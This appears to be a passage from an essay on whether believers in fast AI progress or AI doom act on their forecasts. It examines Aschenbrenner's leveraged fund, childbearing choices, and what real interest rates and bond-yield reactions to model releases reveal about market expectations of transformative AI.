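Leopold Aschenbrenner took far more risk on AI than the owner of an index fund. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, arguing that AI as capable as people could arrive much sooner than most expected. He then founded a hedge fund of the same name. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fund began with about $225 million from backers including the Collison brothers, founders of the payments company Stripe. It bought shares in data-centre operators, memory-chip makers and power suppliers, and borrowed money to increase its bets, reportedly at about four to one.

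By the end of June 2026 the fund had gained 439% for the year after fees, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press, in *华尔街“AI股神”，据传卷入强平风暴* (2026). In July AI infrastructure shares fell sharply, while shares in software companies such as Adobe, which the fund had bet against, rose. The fund's banks demanded more cash to cover their loans, and it had to sell most of its publicly traded shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. If four-to-one leverage means four dollars of shares for every dollar of investors' money, a 25% fall would erase all of that money.

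The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to a letter to investors reported in BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). An investment of $100 in January had grown to $539 by the end of June, then fell to about $189 by the end of September. An investor who put in $100 at the end of June would have had $35 left.

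These results stop just before another fall in AI shares, and the fund's return since September is unknown. At the end of September it held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. SharonAI's shares dropped 58% in October and another 11% in November, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026), though the fund may have sold before then. The fund's largest private holding was Anthropic, which sold shares to the public at $83 on 18 November. Those shares closed at $97.17 that day but traded as low as $73.85 a week later.

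Aschenbrenner's letter describes his new attitude to risk as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." By existential risk he means the fund collapsing. He may still borrow again. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) describes talks with banks about renewed leverage and plans to raise more money in 2027, but neither is settled.

This portfolio is hard to explain unless Aschenbrenner believes in fast AI progress. He borrowed heavily, bet against companies that AI might replace, and bought back into the sector after it nearly ruined him. In his letter he predicts that the leading AI companies will finish 2027 with revenue running above $1 trillion a year. Fund managers earn fees on other people's money, so their statements should be discounted a little, but a manager who only wanted to sound excited about AI could have done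 so with much less debt.

The portfolio is not evidence that he believes in doom. The revenue forecast requires only that customers are still alive at the end of 2027, so an investor who thought the danger was nonsense could have bought the same shares. He has, however, taken the danger seriously enough to work on it. Before founding the fund, he was on OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI smarter than people.

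Betting on AI's rise is easy, as Cowen says, for somebody who buys shares with his own money and waits, but it was not easy for Aschenbrenner, who borrowed to do it. He may well have been right about where AI was heading, but his lenders still wanted their money in July 2026. A household that borrowed because it expected an AI apocalypse would face the same problem. Several leading AI shares lost half their value while the S&P 500 stayed near its record, so a far out-of-the-money put on the whole American market would have paid nothing.

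### Children

Having a child commits a person to the future more than a pension does, because parents can't reverse the decision, while savers can withdraw their money early for a 10% penalty. Critics infer that a believer who starts a family can't really expect the world to end before the child grows up. If believers avoided having children, that would be some evidence of sincerity, because many would be giving up something they badly wanted.

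There seem to be no systematic data on whether believers have fewer children than similar people, or have them later. A simple count would reveal little about the effect of their forecasts, because many believers are young, highly educated and work in technology or research, and people like that tend to have children late whatever they think about AI. A useful survey would have to ask the same people about their plans before and after their forecasts changed, or compare believers with colleagues of the same age who aren't worried.

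Mowshowitz, who has children, responds to the critics by advising worried readers to have children too. He argues that children make the world and their parents' lives better even if the world then ends, and says he would much rather exist for a while than never exist. He doesn't plan to hide the risk from his own children, but sees no use in dwelling on it with them. He would reconsider his advice only for the very few people uniquely placed to reduce the danger, and he tells readers that they aren't among them.

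A person could accept some parts of the argument without the others. One part is that a short happy life is better than none. People who reject this might object more strongly if they feared that AI would bring prolonged suffering rather than a quick death.

Another part concerns the odds and doesn't depend on any view about short lives. A believer with a p(doom) of 10% thinks a child will probably grow up. Even if the chance of catastrophe were one in two, the child's prospects would be similar to those in most of history, when roughly half of all children died before adulthood. People still had children. They had little contraception and often needed the help, so their choices don't prove that they thought the odds acceptable, but it would be odd to infer that they doubted the risk.

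Parents also have children for their own sake. Mowshowitz says that children give people hope and something to protect, and that someone with ten years left may be more eager to spend them raising a child than someone with fifty, who can wait. A short timeline could therefore lead one couple to have a baby now and another to decide against it. Waiting is just as ambiguous, since a couple might delay because they fear for the child or because they expect AI to improve fertility medicine and make them rich.

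### Which cases people hear about

A magazine will run a story about a prominent researcher who has stopped saving for retirement, but not about one who has increased his contributions to get an employer match. People who learn about believers from the news will therefore overestimate how many have stopped planning for the future.

People who answer forum questions are not a random sample of believers either. Those who have changed their lives have more to write about, while those who stopped caring about money may have stopped reading threads about pensions. Critics also see a skewed sample. Caplan knows the believers who talk to economists, and he will notice a believer's mortgage or new baby more readily than a smaller pension contribution, which people rarely mention.

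The share of believers who behave as Soares does is unknown. The magazines could have printed the same stories whether one in five had stopped saving or one in five hundred. Even a good estimate would be useful only with each person's forecast and age, because a sixty-year-old who expects AI to take thirty years has no reason to change her pension.

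## What interest rates say about expectations of advanced AI

Magazine profiles and forum threads cover a few dozen believers at most. Interest rates depend on everyone who saves or borrows, so they aren't skewed by which cases reach the news, but they don't show what any one person believes or does. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term real rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon, whether it turned out well or badly.

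### Why doom and boom both push rates up

Their argument starts from an equation that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

The real interest rate r equals the discount rate ρ plus σ times expected growth g. The discount rate covers impatience and the yearly chance of death. The constant σ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If σ is one, as with logarithmic utility, someone who consumes twice as much gets half the benefit from an extra dollar.

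With impatience of 1% a year, growth of 2% and a constant of one, the real rate is about 3%. A 10% yearly chance of extinction adds about ten points, because a lender who may not be alive to collect wants roughly $1.11 back for each dollar to break even. Growth of 30% instead of 2% adds 28 points. A person who expects to be 30% richer next year will get less out of a dollar then, so she wants about $1.30 back for giving one up now. People with either expectation would rather borrow than save, so the rate has to rise until enough of them will lend.

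Few believers are certain of either future, so Chow and colleagues also use a version of the equation that averages over possible futures. An extra dollar is worth nothing after extinction, and almost nothing after twenty years of 30% growth, when people would be about 190 times richer. A thirty-year bond is therefore valuable mainly in futures where transformative AI has not arrived, and its real yield should rise by roughly the yearly chance of its arrival. Their results fit this rule closely. A 50% chance by 2032, with the same yearly chance afterwards, is about 7% a year, and their model adds 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate. A 20% chance by 2043 is about 1% a year, and the model adds 1.1 points.

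The predicted interest rate barely depends on how likely transformative AI is to kill everyone. On the main timeline, raising that chance from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. We therefore couldn't tell from a high rate alone whether savers expected AI to kill them or make them rich.

The figures for short timelines also assume that the yearly chance never falls. A 50% chance every ten years makes transformative AI about 88% likely within thirty. Many believers instead think the outcome will be decided in the next few years. A thirty-year bond is a poor test of that view because most of its term comes after the danger. The table shows what the same reasoning implies for extinction alone.

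| Chance of extinction | Points added to 10-year real yield | Points added to 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in the next ten years, none later | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 10% in every ten years | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% in the next ten years, none later | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 50% in every ten years | 6.9 | 6.9 |

So even if every investor in the world had a p(doom) like Hinton's, yields might be only about a point higher.

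### What yields have done since

When the post appeared, the American 30-year real rate was about 1.6%, and it had been below zero as recently as March 2022. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in autumn 2021 at a real rate of -2.4%.

Real interest rates have risen a good deal since then. The usual measure is the yield on TIPS, US Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation. At an auction on 20 August 2026, 30-year TIPS sold at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). Six months earlier, the same bond sold at 2.473%. The ten-year real yield was 2.36% in mid-July, up from 2.06% a year before, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026).

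The 30-year rate has risen about 1.4 percentage points since the end of 2022. If AI were the only cause, investors would now be acting as if transformative AI had about a 1.4% chance of arriving each year, or roughly a one in four chance of arriving by the mid-2040s. That would be a real change in expectations, but investors would still expect transformative AI much later than the AI Futures Project does. If they saw a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, the ten-year real yield should be above 8%.

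AI probably isn't the main cause of this year's rise in interest rates. TipsWatch attributes most of the rise to the inflation shock from the war in Iran, along with heavier borrowing by governments and companies. Some of the corporate borrowing presumably pays for data centres, so AI may be raising rates that way, but this wouldn't show that savers expect AI to kill them or make them very rich.

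Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested whether AI news explains the rise in the natural rate, which is the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks to the economy had passed. Many estimates put that rise at about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the natural rate's movements in the three days around each of 26 AI model releases. Over those days it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, depending on the estimate. If AI news had driven the rise, those days should have accounted for much of it. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and the rest remains unexplained. The data end in September 2025, so they don't cover this year's jump.

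### Two readings of a low rate

In their post, Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for low rates. If the efficient market hypothesis holds, prices already reflect the information available to investors, and low rates are evidence that transformative AI is a long way off. Otherwise, investors are making an enormous mistake, and anyone who recognizes it can profit by betting that real rates will rise. Chow and colleagues put the money at stake in US Treasury bonds alone at about $1 trillion.

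Either reading needs a reliable link between interest rates and what people expect. The evidence for a link with expected growth is decent. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, high real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth. But these bonds have existed for only a few decades, and growth and rates both drifted down over that time, so the many data points contain few independent observations. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) added professional forecasters' inflation expectations from 89 countries and again found that higher expected growth went with higher real rates.

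The researchers found essentially no studies of real rates under existential risk, so they relied on studies of individuals who learn that they will live longer or die sooner. They also acknowledge that economists expect the fear of a survivable disaster to lower real rates, because people save more to protect themselves. People who worry about AI in general, with extinction as only one of their worries, might therefore not push real rates up at all.

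At least one believer made the bet the post recommended. The post notes that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly about holding a short position in 30-year government bonds. Yields on long-term TIPS rose between the end of 2022 and August 2026, so someone who shorted them over that period would have been right about the direction. The price of a fund of such bonds typically falls about 20% for each percentage point that yields rise, which suggests a fall of roughly a quarter, before interest. If war and deficits caused the rise in yields, the profit would prove nothing about AI.

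### Nobody gets paid for predicting extinction

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that low rates are not evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. Investors who spot an error usually profit because the event they predicted happens and everyone else then agrees with them, but they can't profit that way if AI kills everyone. A bond trader who correctly bets on extinction will be, in Yudkowsky's words, "dead and not paid", and one who is wrong will be embarrassed and probably fired.

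A later post on the same forum made the argument using a hypothetical machine that pays $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives. Whoever held the machine on the last day would place no value on it, because they would soon be dead or have everything they wanted. Nobody would therefore want to buy it the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the present.

The objection is stronger for bonds than for the machine. Suppose an investor is sure that the world will end in 2040. He doesn't expect a bond that matures in 2056 to be repaid, but he can collect interest until 2035 and then sell it to someone who expects the world to continue. He has no particular reason to sell it today, so its price needn't reflect his belief.

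He has a reason to spend more and save less, but one investor's spending is tiny compared with world saving. The later post's estimate was that the world's assets were worth at least $500 trillion and that people save between a quarter and a third of world output each year. On that view, interest rates would rise only if tens of millions of people saved less, so rates reflect the expectations of the upper middle class more than those of the best-informed traders.

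The three researchers replied that the objection would apply to any bet against a market price. All such bets rely on other investors eventually changing their minds, and people make them every day. They added that some large investors, such as Cathie Wood and Masayoshi Son, already took very advanced AI seriously. They had also anticipated the objection in the original post, arguing that refusing to bet on rising rates makes sense only for someone who both expects AI to take over almost overnight and doubts that markets are efficient. They pointed out that a person who borrows and spends the money gains even if the market never corrects itself.

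The first of these answers is weak, because someone who predicts extinction, unlike most traders, can't count on an event to show who was right. The point about a sudden takeover is better. If AI first made the economy grow by 10% or 20% a year, official statistics would show the growth, companies would compete for loans to build more machines, and real rates would very likely rise while investors were still alive to benefit, whatever they believed about extinction. Low yields are therefore fair evidence that investors don't expect such a boom within the life of the bond, but weak evidence about a catastrophe without warning. This is a problem for the many believers who expect the boom to come first.

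Yudkowsky agrees that someone who knew for certain that the world would end in 2030 shouldn't bother saving for retirement. He denies only that this person could profit by betting on interest rates, and he doubts that economists can predict what rates would do in such strange circumstances. So he accepts the principle behind most criticism of believers' savings, at least for someone who is certain.

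### Yields fall when a new model comes out

The level of interest rates depends on too many things for anyone to isolate the effect of AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at changes in yields instead. The July 2026 version tracks US bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. If investors learn something about the future of AI from a release, long-term yields should move, even on government bonds that have nothing to do with AI.

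Yields fell around AI releases, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi compared these changes with those around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates. From three weeks before a release to three weeks after, long yields fell by more than chance would usually produce. With six weeks on either side, the result is weaker and no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many bonds at once. Sixteen of the thirty dates were in 2025, so the windows overlap a great deal and provide less independent evidence than thirty separate events would.

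On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for general artificial intelligence moved closer around the time of 17 of the releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first 17. That makes coincidence a less likely explanation, and it is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts if faster AI progress means either a boom or extinction.

Their interpretation has changed since the first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). That version used a simple model in which falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth, or see less chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. That September, Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, posted the abstract under the title *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and answered the question "No". The 2026 version says that investors may take transformative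 AI seriously after all, because yields react to it, but leaves open what they expect it to do.

The change seems right, because the simple model gives implausible results. Summed over all 30 releases, its results imply that investors either cut their forecast of yearly growth by about 1.5 percentage points or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 2.9 points. It would be odd for three years of rapid AI progress to make investors that much more pessimistic about growth. For the yearly chance of an extreme outcome to fall by 2.9 points, it must have been at least 2.9% in late 2022, when the whole 30-year real rate was about 1.6%.

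Andrews and Farboodi also test whether fear of extinction alone could explain the movements. Extinction would make ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices in the same proportion. But ordinary long-term bonds gained relative to TIPS, so something else must have changed too, perhaps expected inflation.

### Rival explanations

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose that good news about AI makes the US government a safer borrower. Faster growth would bring in more tax and make the national debt easier to carry, so investors would accept a lower yield. On this account, falling yields are a sign of optimism about AI. If they are right, the price of insurance against an American default should fall when a good model comes out. Andrews and Farboodi checked and found no clear pattern. That counts somewhat against the idea,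 though the insurance they examined covers only five years, and most of the worry about American debt concerns later decades.

They also report a finding from Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields fall around the release of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rise around the release of open ones, which anyone may download and run. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely and closed ones to enrich the shareholders of a few companies. If so, yields depend on who receives the gains as well as how large they are.

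Several economists have built models around that idea. Ricardo Caballero's model starts from the fact that rich people save a larger share of what they have. If an AI boom makes them richer, they have more to lend, and rates fall. In Caleb Maresca's model, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, while those who hold safe bonds may see their wages lose value. The bondholders want more safety, so they bid up bond prices even as growth speeds up. With typical assumptions, the safe rate drops to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

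An earlier model by the same economist points the other way. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will take over people's work and that each household will control a share of the AI workforce that depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households then have a reason to save that the Ramsey rule leaves out, because they are competing for larger shares. If control is proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

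Interest rates rise in the model even though everybody wants to save. Households accept a low ordinary return on capital because owning it also gives them a claim on AI labour later. A loan without that claim has to pay a higher rate to attract their money.

Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), as Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, suggests that AI progress may also raise share prices partly because investors want protection against what AI could do to them. Suppose a worker sees a 10% chance that AI halves her income, and an AI share would pay $5 in that case and 50 cents otherwise. Its average payout is 95 cents. But with logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth twice as much to her when her income has halved, so, ignoring interest, she would pay up to about $1.45 per share for a small holding.

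These models conflict, and the evidence so far doesn't settle which is closest to the real economy. But they weaken the inference from low yields to long timelines. If good news about AI can lower yields, a 3% yield is compatible with investors who expect a great deal from AI but don't expect to share equally in the gains. It is much harder to reconcile with enough savers believing that everybody will probably be dead in ten years and acting on that belief. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't reflected in interest rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

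### One believer in a very large market

A low yield shows that the investors who hold most of the money in the bond market disagree with believers, as believers would readily admit. This gives believers a reason to wonder whether they are wrong, but it is hardly a reason for anyone else to think they are lying, because their own trades are far too small to affect the price. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasury bonds when Chow and colleagues wrote. If 10,000 believers each sold $500,000 worth, they would sell 0.03% of that total.

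A believer's own bond holdings would be better evidence of whether he doubts his forecast than bond yields are. Christiano's short position suggests that he meant what he said about AI, since shorting government bonds is usually a deliberate bet. A believer who has made no bet on rates may expect Nvidia shares to return more if he is right about the boom, which would have been a sensible view in 2023.
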